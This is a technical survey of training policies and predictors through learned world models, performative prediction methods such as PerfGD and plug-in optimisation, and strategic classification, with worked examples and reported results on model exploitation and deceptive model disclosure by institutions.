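Step 2 is ordinary training on fixed labels, so the world model can lower its loss only by predicting better. Its predictions affect the policy and therefore later records, but no gradient connects those records to the world model's parameters, so this training does not push the model to steer anything.

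However, the trained model supplies the derivative of the next state with respect to the action, which the policy's influence term requires. Suppose the concert website trains a network on past concerts, and the network correctly learns that the chance of a sell-out is 0.36 + 0.4p. Although the network was only fitted to records, a forecaster trained through it at p = 0.6 receives the gradient of −0.08 and raises its forecast to 0.8, just as it would with a response model that a programmer wrote.

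Step 3 freezes the world model because otherwise the gradient of the predicted return would also update it, and training could raise that return by making the predictions more optimistic. Freezing holds the model's parameters constant but still lets derivatives pass from its outputs to its inputs. A stop-gradient on the predicted states would block the gradient that reaches the policy through those states, so the policy would learn only from reward terms that depend directly on its actions, such as a penalty for jerky movements.

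Like the learned correction to the drone simulator, a world model can learn effects that nobody chose to include. A model trained on recordings of a robot among people may learn how people react to the robot, and a policy trained through that model could then learn to use those reactions.

### Dreamer and agents that only sample

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) applied the loop to agents that see only camera images. Its agent, Dreamer, compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts future latent states without generating images. The policy's gradient runs from predicted values back through the predicted latent states to the actions. Across 20 simulated control tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 after 5 million steps, compared with 786 after 100 million steps for D4PG, the best agent without a world model.

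DreamerV2, introduced in Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, trains its policy with a loss in which a weight ρ mixes REINFORCE, a sampled-score method, with backpropagation through the dynamics. The latent states are discrete, so backpropagation needs straight-through estimates. Backpropagation worked substantially better for continuous control and REINFORCE for Atari games, so each got all the weight in its own domain. Without passing policy gradients through the dynamics, DreamerV2 became the first agent to reach human-level performance on the 55-game Atari benchmark by learning purely inside a separately trained world model.

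Several recent robot systems also use the world model only to try out actions. *Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model* (Han and Yilmaz, 2026) runs PPO inside a frozen model based on DreamerV2. *WoVR* (2026) uses GRPO on imagined rollouts to improve robot policies that take images and language instructions as input. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewinds a video-generating model to an earlier decision, tries alternative actions, and trains the policy on labels that rank those actions by how often they led to success.

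| Agent | How the policy learns inside the model | Policy gradient through the dynamics? |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Backpropagation from predicted values | Yes |
| DreamerV2, continuous control | Backpropagation with straight-through estimates | Yes |
| DreamerV2, Atari | REINFORCE | No |
| World-Action Model | PPO | No |
| WoVR | GRPO | No |
| Rollback | Tree search, then training on the ranked actions | No |

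All of these agents learn to influence outcomes. Those without a gradient through the dynamics do so by comparing the scores of imagined outcomes.

### SuperMimic

In *SuperMimic* (October 2026), Liao, Shao and colleagues used the loop to train a Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate recorded human movements. They collected the world model's training data from 4,096 simulated copies of the robot in MuJoCo Warp, which is not differentiable. The world model is a plain network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units. Its inputs are the robot's state, the action and physical details such as friction, and it is trained on windows of eight steps. The policy is then trained on imagined rollouts of 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds, with a critic to estimate the value of what comes after.

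SuperMimic's policy, trained on 264 hours of motion data, overtook the released version of SONIC, a leading PPO-trained controller, within three hours of training on one GPU. SONIC had trained for seven days on 128 GPUs. On 129,514 motions, SuperMimic failed 25 times after those three hours, and SONIC failed 179 times. After 9.8 hours on two GPUs, SuperMimic had no failures. Both systems had trained on these motions, so the counts don't measure how well either performs on new ones. The systems also used different GPUs and different amounts of training data.

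A smaller experiment on 40 motion clips was better controlled. SuperMimic reached a return of 0.82, where 1 is the maximum, in 1.2 hours on one GPU. PPO trained in the simulator with the same motions, rewards and network sizes. It reached 0.60 after 18 hours on one GPU and 0.72 on eight.

Part of this advantage comes from the world model running more than ten times faster than the simulator. Liao and colleagues also ran PPO inside a learned world model to isolate the effect of the gradient. Backpropagation matched PPO's best return there with about 1/64 as many imagined steps.

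The policy also worked on a real G1, which performed a skipping jump, a side roll and a 360° flip. Learned derivatives don't seem to be much of a handicap on this task. Lu and Chen's run with exact gradients took 20 minutes and had the same target of 0.82. *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (He, Bakowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that later versions of the SuperMimic method take about three minutes. Much of that speedup came from faster software.

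### DynaMimic

SuperMimic's network has to learn the robot's mechanics from scratch, although engineers already know the masses, joints and equations of motion. In *DynaMimic* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, November 2026), the network predicts only what is hard to calculate: the contact force and torque on each of 15 body parts, plus a small correction for effects such as joint friction. Standard equations of motion then give the next state. The network's output layer rules out impossible forces, such as a downward pull from the ground or more friction than the surface allows.

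The world model trains on the recorded states and the contact forces the simulator had already computed. The policy trains as in SuperMimic, over 32 imagined steps with a critic, and its gradient passes through the equations of motion and the predicted forces.

| Test | Measure | SuperMimic | DynaMimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 full motions | Return | 0.826 | 0.830 |
| 60 full motions | Position error | 1,284 mm | 1,045 mm |
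| 60 full motions | Error relative to the pelvis | 41.5 mm | 39.6 mm |
| 18 difficult passages | Return | 0.782 | 0.812 |
| 18 difficult passages | Error relative to the pelvis | 61.5 mm | 49.4 mm |
| 22 parkour motions, with terrain maps | Position error | 66.2 mm | 56.3 mm |

Both robots completed all 60 motions, which last between 102 and 306 seconds. The 18.6 percent drop in position error over the full motions came mostly from less drift across the floor, since the error relative to the pelvis fell by less than 5 percent. Posture improved more in the difficult passages. In motions where hands, knees or other parts besides the feet touch the ground, DynaMimic helped most when the movement was also intense. Xing and colleagues trained only one policy per method and dataset, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. A real humanoid, the A3, used their policies to get up from the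 floor, turn a cartwheel and vault over a box.

### Why training finds a model's errors

A learned world model is reliable only near the data it was trained on. *RENEW* (2026) describes the central vulnerability of this kind of training as model exploitation, where gains appear in the model but not in the real world.

The policy maximizes the predicted return, which is the true return plus the model's error, so the gradient it follows is the sum of both gradients. Gradient ascent therefore increases the error as readily as the true return. It moves the policy toward actions whose results the model overestimates and away from those it underestimates, so the remaining errors tend to be overestimates. When actions have hundreds of dimensions, the gradient also gives the combined change to all of them that raises the prediction fastest, even if no recorded action lies in that direction. Hafner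 and colleagues noted that earlier work commonly avoided using gradients in order to be robust to model errors.

Training on sampled rollouts can also go wrong because of errors in the world model. *WoVR* describes long imagined rollouts that drift into physically impossible events and end in a false success, which training then reinforces. In a video model of block stacking, for example, a block might stay upright when it should topple.

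He and colleagues extended SuperMimic to a simulated human body with 700 muscles. When they started training the policy without first training the world model, and without limiting the critic's estimates, the imagined return rose to more than ten times the highest possible return. They fixed this by first training the world model alone for 200 rounds and by capping the critic's estimates at the value of perfect performance.

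When He and colleagues doubled the policy's learning rate early in training, half of the repeated runs stalled with an imagined return of 0.6, while the return on new motions was only 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers think the policy probably moved into unfamiliar states faster than the world model and critic could learn about them.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that, for environments with finitely many states and actions, nearly every imperfect model, however accurate, is exploitable on large sets of policies. The exceptions are models that give all policies the same ranking as the real environment and cases where every policy scores the same. The proof relies on the fact that if the return in the model and the return in the real environment have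 gradients in different directions, some small change to the policy improves one and worsens the other. The result holds even among policies that are already close to the best.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a pair of policies or that the loss would be large. For large reversals, the paper gives a safe limit on the planning horizon:

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

Here each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, δ is the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, and ε is the largest reversal the developer will tolerate. H is the limit on 1/(1 − γ), the effective number of steps planned ahead with discount factor γ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001 it is 101, so a model that is 100 times as accurate allows planning only about nine times as far. δ is also a very strict measure of error, because it equals 1 whenever two models each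 predict a single next state with certainty and those states differ at all.

### Ways to limit exploitation

Shorter imagined rollouts give errors less time to build up. In SuperMimic, extending the rollout from 64 to 128 steps nearly tripled the time to reach the target return and lowered the final return, although noisier gradients could also explain this. But without a critic, training failed with rollouts of 16 steps or fewer. *WoVR* keeps rollouts short by starting many of them just before decisive moments, such as the robot touching an object.

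Replanning from the real state also helps. *Dream-MPC* (2026) improves actions by gradient steps through a world model and plans again after every real step. Over 30 test episodes of one swing-up task, its predicted returns stayed close to the actual ones. Similarly, He and colleagues used five gradient steps through the world model to adjust each of the trained policy's actions before the simulated body carried it out. This cut the position error by 26 percent, from 18.2 to 13.5 millimetres. But when they trained the policy to reproduce such adjusted actions, it learned more slowly. They believe this was partly because the gradients led the policy to regions where the model was inaccurate. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) updates the policy's own parameters while the policy is in use.

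Another option is to take only the derivatives from the model, as Jordan and Rumelhart suggested. Liao and colleagues describe a recent system, DMO, that runs its rollouts in a simulator and backpropagates through a learned model. They report that it needed about a tenth as many samples as PPO, but every policy update requires new simulator rollouts.

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately on the same records. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, so the program can subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average predicted return. Suppose three models predict returns of 9, 10 and 11 for one plan and 4, 12 and 20 for another. The second plan has the higher average, 12 against 10, but subtracting one standard deviation lowers its score to 5.5 and the first plan's to 9.2. The penalty does not correct errors that all the models share.

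Fresh data can correct shared errors if the policy visits the states where they occur. Luo and colleagues tested this on a real robot that pulled wooden blocks out of a tower, with 150 trials for each condition. The policy succeeded in 64.7 percent of trials with a frozen world model and 69.3 percent with a model they kept updating on the robot's own attempts, a difference of only seven successes. The average number of blocks removed in a row rose more clearly, from 1.9 to 2.6.

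### Accurate predictions with wrong derivatives

A world model's training loss measures how close its predictions are to the recorded outcomes. Policy training depends on the slope of those predictions, which can be wrong even when the predictions are nearly perfect. If the concert network learned 0.36 + 0.4p + 0.001 sin(1000p), its predictions would never be off by more than 0.001, but its slope would vary between −0.6 and 1.4 instead of staying at 0.4. A network whose predictions were all too high by 0.1 would have a higher loss but the correct slope.

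One of DynaMimic's experiments gives weak evidence of this difference. A version without information about the position and speed of each body part had 30 percent higher prediction error than a SuperMimic model that had it, but the policy trained through the DynaMimic version had 6 percent lower position error. This may be because known mechanics give better derivatives than a network that has to learn them. However, the returns were almost equal, and there was only one run of each, so the result is inconclusive.

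Han and Yilmaz argue that training a model only to predict images doesn't explicitly push it to represent what matters for action. They added a second task, in which the model must infer from two successive images which action the robot took. A standard score for similarity between predicted and real images barely changed, from 0.807 to 0.814, but average success on eight manipulation tasks after PPO training inside the model was 92.8 percent, compared with 79.8 percent for the original model. This shows that image accuracy is a poor guide to a model's usefulness for control. It doesn't show that the model's derivatives improved, because PPO doesn't use them.

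Training a world model on passive records can make its gradients with respect to actions systematically wrong. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes between models that learn regularities from observation alone and models that predict how the environment responds to actions. A video model with no action input has no derivative with respect to actions. Even a model that takes actions as input can fail to separate an action's effect from the reasons someone chose it.

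Suppose a concert sells out with probability b + 0.4p, where p is the forecast and b is higher for more popular bands. The staff who made past forecasts knew the bands well and were always accurate, so 60 percent of concerts with a forecast of 0.6 sold out, as did 90 percent of those with a forecast of 0.9. A network trained on these forecasts and outcomes learns that the chance of a sell-out equals the forecast. No other prediction based on the forecast alone fits the records better. But the network's slope is 1 because it includes the effect of popularity, while the true effect of the forecast is 0.4.

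The website now trains its forecast for a concert with b = 0.36 through this network, starting at 0.6. The gradient is −0.2 instead of −0.08, and the forecast climbs to 1, where the network predicts that the concert is certain to sell out and the loss is zero. At that forecast, the concert actually sells out with probability 0.76, and the expected loss is 0.24, the same as at the start. An ensemble wouldn't reveal the error, since every network trained on these records would learn the same slope.

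Adding popularity as an input may not help either. In these records the forecast p is always b/0.6, so three formulas fit every concert equally well: b + 0.4p, p alone, and b/0.6 alone. Their slopes with respect to p are 0.4, 1 and 0, and we could not tell which is right from more records of the same kind.

Telling them apart requires the website's forecasts to vary for reasons unrelated to popularity. SuperMimic's training data have such variation, because the program adds random noise to every action and records the noisy action along with the robot's state. Records of how people responded to past prices, recommendations or forecasts often lack it, unless someone deliberately varied the outputs or a change to the deployed system happened to vary them.

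## Estimating how data shift in response to a deployed predictor

If a developer has no simulator, and no records in which past outputs varied independently of other causes, they can estimate the shift only by deploying different models and measuring how the data change. The estimate has to be fairly accurate, because a learner that overestimates its influence can do worse than one that ignores it.

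### What a wrong slope costs

Suppose a learner picks a number x. It gains xz, where z is a random quantity such as demand, and pays x²/2. The mean of z is 1 + 0.2x, so a higher x raises z slightly. The expected payoff is x − 0.3x², and its derivative is

(1 + 0.2x − x) + 0.2x.

The part in brackets is the direct term, which treats the mean of z as fixed. The rest is the influence term. Retraining uses only the direct term and settles at x = 1.25. Following the full gradient leads to x = 1.667, where the payoff is highest.

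Now suppose the learner has deployed x = 0 and knows that the mean of z is then 1, but wrongly estimates the slope as 0.3 instead of 0.2. It calculates the payoff as x − 0.2x², so it picks x = 2.5 and expects a payoff of 1.25. The actual payoff is 0.625, which is less than the payoff from retraining.

| Learner | Final x | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains and ignores its influence | 1.25 | 0.781 |
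| Follows the full gradient with the true slope, 0.2 | 1.667 | 0.833 |
| Plans from a formula with slope 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Uses slope 0.3 but measures the mean of z after every step | 2.0 | 0.800 |

The learner in the last row has the same wrong slope but uses it only for the influence term. Its direct term comes from fresh data, which partly corrects the mistake. A learner that plans entirely from its formula beats retraining only if its slope estimate is between 0.10 and 0.26. A learner that uses fresh measurements beats retraining with any estimate between 0 and 0.32. Overestimating the slope is more dangerous for the planner than underestimating it, because at a slope of 0.5 its formula has no maximum and it would pick the largest x allowed.

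Ignoring a predictor's influence on the data can also lead to the worst available choice. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, analyse the same payoff with a mean of εx. For ε below 1, retraining settles at x = 0. But the expected payoff is (ε − ½)x², which is lowest at x = 0 when ε is above ½.

### Performative gradient descent

*Performative gradient descent* (PerfGD), which Izzo and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates the slope from the learner's own recent deployments. Each round has four steps:

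1. The learner deploys the current model and collects data.
2. It averages the gradient of the loss over these data, holding them fixed. This is the direct term.
3. It summarizes the data by a few numbers, such as the mean, and compares them with the numbers from earlier deployments. This shows how the distribution moves with the parameters.
4. It computes the influence term from those slopes, adds it to the direct term and takes a gradient step.

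The first rounds use only the direct term, because the learner has nothing yet to compare. In the example, a learner that starts at x = 1 sees a mean of 1.2. With a step size of 0.5, the direct term moves x to 1.1, where the mean is 1.22. The mean rose by 0.02 while x rose by 0.1, so the slope is 0.2. The next step uses both terms and moves x to 1.27, past the point where retraining stops.

Step 4 requires a formula for the data's distribution. For one-dimensional Gaussian data with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the influence term is the average of

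ℓ(z; θ) · (dμ/dθ) · (z − μ)/σ².

This is a sampled-score estimate, but the randomness comes from the data people generate, so the learner doesn't have to add noise to its own output.

Noise makes step 3 difficult. If z has a standard deviation of 1 and the learner collects 500 values per deployment, the slope it estimates from x = 1 and x = 1.1 has a standard error of 0.63, three times the slope. Deployments at x = 0 and x = 2 would reduce the standard error to 0.03. But if the response is curved, widely spaced deployments give an average slope rather than the slope at the current model. Izzo and colleagues' bound on the gradient error includes both the effect of noise, which grows as the steps get smaller, and the effect of curvature, which grows as they get larger.

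The simulations of PerfGD used 500 data points per round. In one, a seller set prices between 0 and 5 for five products, and average demand for each was about 6.5 minus 1.5 times its price. Retraining treats demand as fixed, so a higher price looks profitable as long as anyone is buying. Retraining therefore raised prices to about 4.4, where average demand is zero and the seller earns nothing on average. PerfGD raised prices in the same way during 14 warm-up rounds, then lowered them until they settled near 2.2, where expected revenue is about 36.

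In a simulated spam filter whose spammers adjusted their emails, PerfGD's loss was about 9 percent lower than retraining's. In a regression task where the data shifted very strongly in response to the model, PerfGD's loss was less than a tenth of retraining's. The simulated data had the form that PerfGD assumes, so these results show its gains under favourable conditions.

### Moving each data point

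PerfGD needs a formula for the whole distribution, which a bank or the developer of a spam filter is unlikely to have. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that the developer knows the form of the change. Its *push-forward model* is a differentiable function φ, of the kind introduced earlier, that turns each person's original data into their data after deployment. The original data can have any distribution.

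The influence term is then a pathwise gradient through φ. In the example, φ adds 0.2x to every data point. The payoff changes by x per unit of z, and z changes by 0.2 per unit of x, so every data point gives the same value, 0.2x, which is 0.25 at x = 1.25. PerfGD's formula also averages 0.25 there, but with σ = 1 its values from single data points have a standard deviation of 0.39.

Cyffers and colleagues calculated this gap for squared error on d-dimensional Gaussian data. When the model's estimate matches the current mean, the sampled-score version has (d² + 6d + 8)/4 times the variance of the pathwise version. With ten dimensions, the variance is 42 times as large, or 6 times as large with the best possible baseline.

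The coefficients of φ usually have to be estimated from data too. Cyffers and colleagues start them at zero and refit them after each deployment, using ridge regression on all the data so far. Ridge regression keeps the estimates small until the data support larger ones, so early training resembles retraining, and the influence term grows as data accumulate. They have no proof that this converges, but in a seven-dimensional simulation it did about as well as training with the true coefficients.

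They also simulated house sellers who adjust three characteristics of a listing, for example by counting another room as a bedroom, to make a classifier rate the house as expensive. Across 20 runs, their method began to outperform retraining as the adjustments grew larger.

### Fitting a response model first

*Plug-in* methods finish estimating the response before they optimize anything. The method in *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) deploys a wide range of models, fits a response model to the resulting data, and then finds the parameters with the lowest performative risk under that response model. The last step requires no more deployments. The learner that ended at x = 2.5 worked this way.

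Miller and colleagues had earlier analysed a version for data that shift in proportion to the model's parameters. Their learner deploys randomly drawn models and estimates the shift by least squares, then deploys a model with all parameters at zero to sample the data without any shift. For a model with d parameters and data with about d dimensions, it needs on the order of d/Δ samples to get within Δ of the lowest risk. Methods that only compare losses at nearby models need about d²/Δ² samples.

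In Miller and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation, when the response was weak, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while a derivative-free method hadn't fully converged after a million. When they made the response a million times stronger, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, but the derivative-free method never produced a useful predictor, even after extensive tuning.

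In that simulation, the response model had the right form. Lin and Zrnic asked what happens when it doesn't, and proved that the excess risk of a plug-in method is at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The statistical error comes from limited data and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples. More data does not remove the misspecification error, which comes from fitting the wrong kind of response model. A general-purpose search that assumes no response model avoids that error, but the bound on excess risk for one such algorithm shrinks only as n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters, halving that bound takes about 2,000 times as much data, while halving the statistical error takes four times as much.

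In one of their examples, a wrong model still helps. A forecast θ changes the probability of an event to 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², but the learner fits a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. If it tries forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, β approaches μ + 0.75η. Suppose μ = 0.2 and η = 0.1. The learner then picks a forecast of about 0.81, which has a squared-error risk of 0.205. Retraining gets 0.216, and the best possible risk is 0.200, at a forecast of 1. The straight-line model therefore achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement over retraining.

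Lin and Zrnic found the same pattern in simulations with 5 and 10 parameters. With a correct response model, the excess risk fell quickly toward zero. When they added a quadratic effect that the response model lacked, the excess risk fell just as quickly but levelled off above zero. PerfGD and the derivative-free method improved much more slowly.

### When deployments identify the response

All these methods assume that when the data change between deployments, the change in the model caused it. Suppose a learner raises x by 0.1 at each deployment while the mean of z also rises by 0.01 each time for an unrelated reason, such as a growing market. The learner will estimate a slope of 0.3 instead of 0.2, which is the error that led to x = 2.5. PerfGD is vulnerable to this because its parameters tend to drift in one direction over time, as markets do. Deploying models in random order removes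 the correlation between the parameters and time.

Random variation also limits the harm from an incomplete response model. In another of Lin and Zrnic's examples, people respond to several of the predictor's parameters, but the response model leaves one out. If the learner varied the parameters independently, it still estimates the other parameters' effects correctly, and its error is limited to the missing effect.

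The data must also have time to respond. If only half the change in z has happened when the learner measures it, the learner will estimate a slope of 0.1. Planning from that slope leads to x = 1.25, no better than retraining. Lin and Zrnic acknowledge that real data take time to shift, and suggest modelling the delay.

The deployments must also vary in enough directions. PerfGD needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so a network with a million parameters, redeployed daily, would need more than 2,700 years. Outside knowledge about how people respond can reduce the number of deployments needed. In the spam experiment, Izzo and colleagues built into the algorithm the fact that only spammers respond, and only to one of the filter's two parameters.

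| Method | Assumed in advance | Deployments needed |
|---|---|---|
| PerfGD | A formula for the data's distribution | At least one per model parameter |
| Push-forward model with fitted coefficients | How each data point moves, up to some unknown coefficients | About one per parameter for a first estimate |
| Plug-in optimization | A family of possible responses | A wide spread at the start, then none |
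| Derivative-free search | Almost nothing about the response | Usually many more than the others |

These counts understate the burden when deployment affects people. Izzo and colleagues assume that deploying a model is difficult but collecting more data from it is easy, which suits a company that updates its model every few days. Miller and colleagues' first stage draws a new random model for every sample, so a bank using it would score each applicant by a different arbitrary rule. So far, the evidence for these methods comes from simulated responses, even when the underlying records are real.

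### Showing people a different model

So far, people have responded to the same model that makes the decisions. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* studies institutions that separate the two. An institution is deceptive in this sense if it discloses one model, with parameters θ_D, while secretly deciding with another, θ_M. Its expected loss is

the expected value of ℓ(z; θ_M), with z drawn from D(θ_D).

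Gradient descent on both sets of parameters splits the usual gradient into its two terms. The secret model gets the direct term, so it learns to fit the data as they are. Because the disclosed model gets only the influence term, it is trained to change people's behaviour in whatever way helps the secret model, and not to describe the real decisions accurately.

In the example with x and z, suppose people respond to a disclosed value that can be at most 5, while the payoff depends on a secret value. The gradient pushes the disclosed value up to 5, which raises the mean of z to 2. The best secret value is then 2, which gives a payoff of 2.0, compared with 0.833 for the best honest choice.

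The paper proves that deception lowers the institution's loss whenever the best honest model is not also stable, provided the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters. For example, at the best honest choice, x = 1.667, the mean of z is 1.333, so the learner could keep showing 1.667 while secretly using 1.333, and its payoff would rise to 0.889.

One experiment simulates an airline that advertises one price on comparison sites and charges another. It covers 100 products, with an average base price of 6 and average demand of 9 at that price. Demand falls by 1.5 for each unit added to the advertised price, and either price can differ from the base by up to 5. To represent the risk of getting caught, the paper adds a penalty, the *deception cost*, proportional to the squared distance between the two models. The table shows the best prices for a product with average values, calculated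 from these formulas.

| Weight of the penalty | Advertised price | Price charged | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 11.0 | 181.5 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 81.8 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 59.4 |
| 128 | 5.98 | 6.02 | 54.3 |
| Honest pricing | 6.0 | 6.0 | 54.0 |

The second experiment used real loan records with 11 features per applicant and a small neural network as the credit model. The applicants' responses were simulated, with each applicant changing their features in the direction the disclosed model rewarded. Deceptive training gave the bank higher accuracy than honest PerfGD, which was more accurate than retraining. A penalty weak enough to preserve this advantage left the two models far apart, and a very strong penalty pushed accuracy below the honest optimum. The paper concludes that institutions have little reason to restrain themselves and that regulators should hold them accountable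 for what they disclose.

These figures measure how much a deployer could earn by deceiving people who trust the disclosed model completely. In the airline simulation, customers attracted by a price of 1 then pay 11. Real customers would often notice, but applicants for credit may never learn how the bank scored them.

### Performative optimality as a goal

Izzo and colleagues say the primary objective of training is a low loss after deployment, and they criticize earlier work for accepting stability instead. Their argument is persuasive when the loss measures what people care about. Miller and colleagues give the example of a lender that wants accurate forecasts and a low default rate. The lender can add a penalty for defaults to its loss, but the penalty is a constant during retraining, so its gradient is zero and only the influence term can train the model to reduce defaults.

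When the loss measures only predictive accuracy, the same term can favour a harmful outcome, as it did with the bank run. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, the forecast is θx, where x is a fixed feature, and the outcome y is random with mean θx. Larger outcomes are less predictable, so the performatively optimal θ is 0, which makes every outcome zero. The loss is the same whether y counts infections, where zero would be excellent, or measures income, where it would be terrible.

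Like the best-scoring concert forecast, the optimal model can be inaccurate, sometimes by a wide margin. In Izzo and colleagues' regression experiment, the optimal model predicts that the outcome falls by about 0.84 per unit of the feature, but once the model is in use, the outcome rises by about 0.26. The model still has a much lower loss than the stable model because it keeps the outcomes, and therefore the errors, small.

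Adding welfare to the loss is harder than it sounds. Suppose y is income and follows the exponential distribution in Miller and colleagues' example, x is 1 for everyone, and a designer wants an average income of 10. Miller and colleagues suggest penalizing the squared distance of each outcome from the target. However heavily the designer weights this penalty, the average income never gets above 5, because the penalty also increases with the spread of incomes, which grows with the average.

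Some losses measure neither accuracy nor welfare, and minimizing them can help or harm the people who respond. The seller in Izzo and colleagues' simulation sought only revenue, but when it accounted for its influence, it charged half the prices that retraining had reached. The deceptive airline also maximized revenue, and its customers paid nearly twice the honest price.

The starting point can determine which stable outcome results, as it did with the bank run, so stability is not a neutral alternative. In the income example, if the first model forecasts low incomes, incomes stay low. The forecasts are then accurate, so retraining doesn't change them.

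## Classifiers trained through a model of how people respond to them

A developer can also work out each person's response from what that person wants and how hard it is for them to change, instead of estimating from past deployments how a population shifts. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues formulated this approach, called *strategic classification*, in 2016. For example, a bank that publishes its rule for approving loans chooses the rule expecting applicants to alter their applications to satisfy it. Each applicant's response is then the solution to a small optimization problem, and the influence term requires the derivative of that solution.

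### A threshold that applicants can see

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a training programme, with test scores spread evenly from 0 to 2. Those who score at least 0.6 are qualified. Each applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 2 for every unit they add to their score. Raising a score this way doesn't make anyone more qualified, and is known as *gaming*. Applicants will therefore raise their scores by up to 0.5 if that gets them accepted, and will stop exactly at the acceptance threshold because a higher score brings no further benefit.

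With a threshold of 0.6, everyone who starts at 0.1 or above gets in, including 250 unqualified people. Raising the threshold to 1.1 admits only the 700 qualified applicants, but the 250 of them who start between 0.6 and 1.1 have to move up to 1.1 to get in. For an applicant who starts at 0.6, the burden of moving up is as large as the benefit of acceptance.

| Threshold | Unqualified people accepted | Total paid by unqualified applicants | Total paid by qualified applicants |
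|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 250 | 125 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 125 | 94 | 31 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 125 |

Applicants spend 125 in total at each of these thresholds. Raising the threshold only shifts spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones. A loss that counts errors leaves out this spending, so it is lowest at a threshold of 1.1.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) also notes that, for test scores in general, a threshold below the true one can only hurt the learner. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) shows that a learner who knows how everyone will respond can, in principle, shift the classifier and lose no accuracy to gaming. It adds that another classifier might be about as accurate and burden people less.

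Ordinary retraining stops at 0.85, short of 1.1. At 0.6, the applicants who moved are all unqualified and sit exactly at the threshold, so a slightly higher threshold fits the data best. Retraining keeps raising the threshold until 0.85, where half of the applicants at the threshold are qualified. Beyond that, a higher threshold would fit the current data worse because it would reject more qualified people than unqualified ones. Only the influence term takes into account that the qualified applicants would move up with the threshold.

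### Differentiating a person's choice

A hard threshold makes this influence difficult to compute, because an applicant for whom the threshold rises just out of reach drops abruptly back to their original score. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, replaced the abrupt choice with a smooth one. They start from the standard response model, in which a person with features x chooses

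Δ(x) = the x′ that maximizes h(x′) − c(x, x′).

Here c is the cost of changing x to x′, and h is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so acceptance is worth 2. They replace h with an S-shaped curve,

σ(z) = ½√((z/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½√((z/τ − 1)² + 1),

where z is the classifier's score before it becomes a yes or no. The temperature τ controls how closely the curve resembles a step.

The first square root curves upward and the second, with its minus sign, curves downward. Standard solvers need an objective that curves downward everywhere, so the program replaces the first square root with its tangent line at the current x′ and solves the easier problem. It then takes a new tangent at the solution and repeats, usually for at most five rounds. The last of these problems becomes a *response layer*, a part of the network that outputs the solution to an optimization problem. The layer takes a person's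 original features and the classifier's weights, and passes the altered features to the classifier.

The backward pass uses *implicit differentiation*. Write U(x′, θ) for the person's smoothed benefit minus cost, where θ stands for the classifier's parameters. At the best choice x*, the slope of U with respect to x′ is zero. If θ changes slightly, x* must change by just enough to keep the slope at zero, which gives

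dx*/dθ = −(∂²U/∂x′²)⁻¹ · ∂²U/∂x′∂θ.

The program needs only these second derivatives at the solution, so it doesn't have to backpropagate through the solver's steps. Suppose θ is a threshold, the cost is (x′ − x)², and the benefit curve has a second derivative of −6 at the applicant's chosen score. Then ∂²U/∂x′² is −6 − 2 = −8 and ∂²U/∂x′∂θ is 6, so dx′/dθ is 6/8 = 0.75. If the threshold rises by 0.01, the applicant raises their score by about 0.0075.

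The response layer works only if the classifier's score is linear in the features that people can change. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) removes this restriction by having each person look for the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted, provided its cost is below 2. It applies implicit differentiation to the conditions that this constrained solution satisfies.

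### Accuracy with and without the response

Levanon and Rosenfeld tested their layer on real records with simulated responses. One dataset described 7,076 users of a social network, half of them spammers. An ordinary linear classifier was 81 percent accurate when users didn't respond to it and about 54 percent accurate, barely better than chance, when they gamed it. An algorithm from the original 2016 work reached about 69 percent when users' costs nearly matched its assumptions, and fell to 50 percent as the costs moved further from those assumptions. Training through the response layer brought accuracy back to about 80 percent across most of the range of costs.

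They also predicted bankruptcies from the financial histories of 422 firms, which could alter only their latest figures. A recurrent network trained through the response layer performed roughly 15 percent better than one trained without accounting for gaming.

These tests gave the training program the true cost of each change. On synthetic data, accuracy was about 100 percent with the right costs but 74 percent when the program used costs four times too high. Training against the worst case in a range of possible costs raised this to 91 percent. A mistake about which changes are possible lowered accuracy more. When people could move only along a curve but the program modeled them as moving freely, accuracy was 52 percent, compared with 89 percent for a classifier trained without any model of responses.

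These comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from the gradient through the response, since a program can also simulate the response and put a stop-gradient on it. Geary and colleagues trained small neural networks on nine datasets with and without the stop-gradient, using the same response model. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions after simulated gaming.

| Dataset | Response ignored | Direct term only | Direct and influence terms |
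|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.8 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| Credit card default | 81.6 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Employee | 74.9 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
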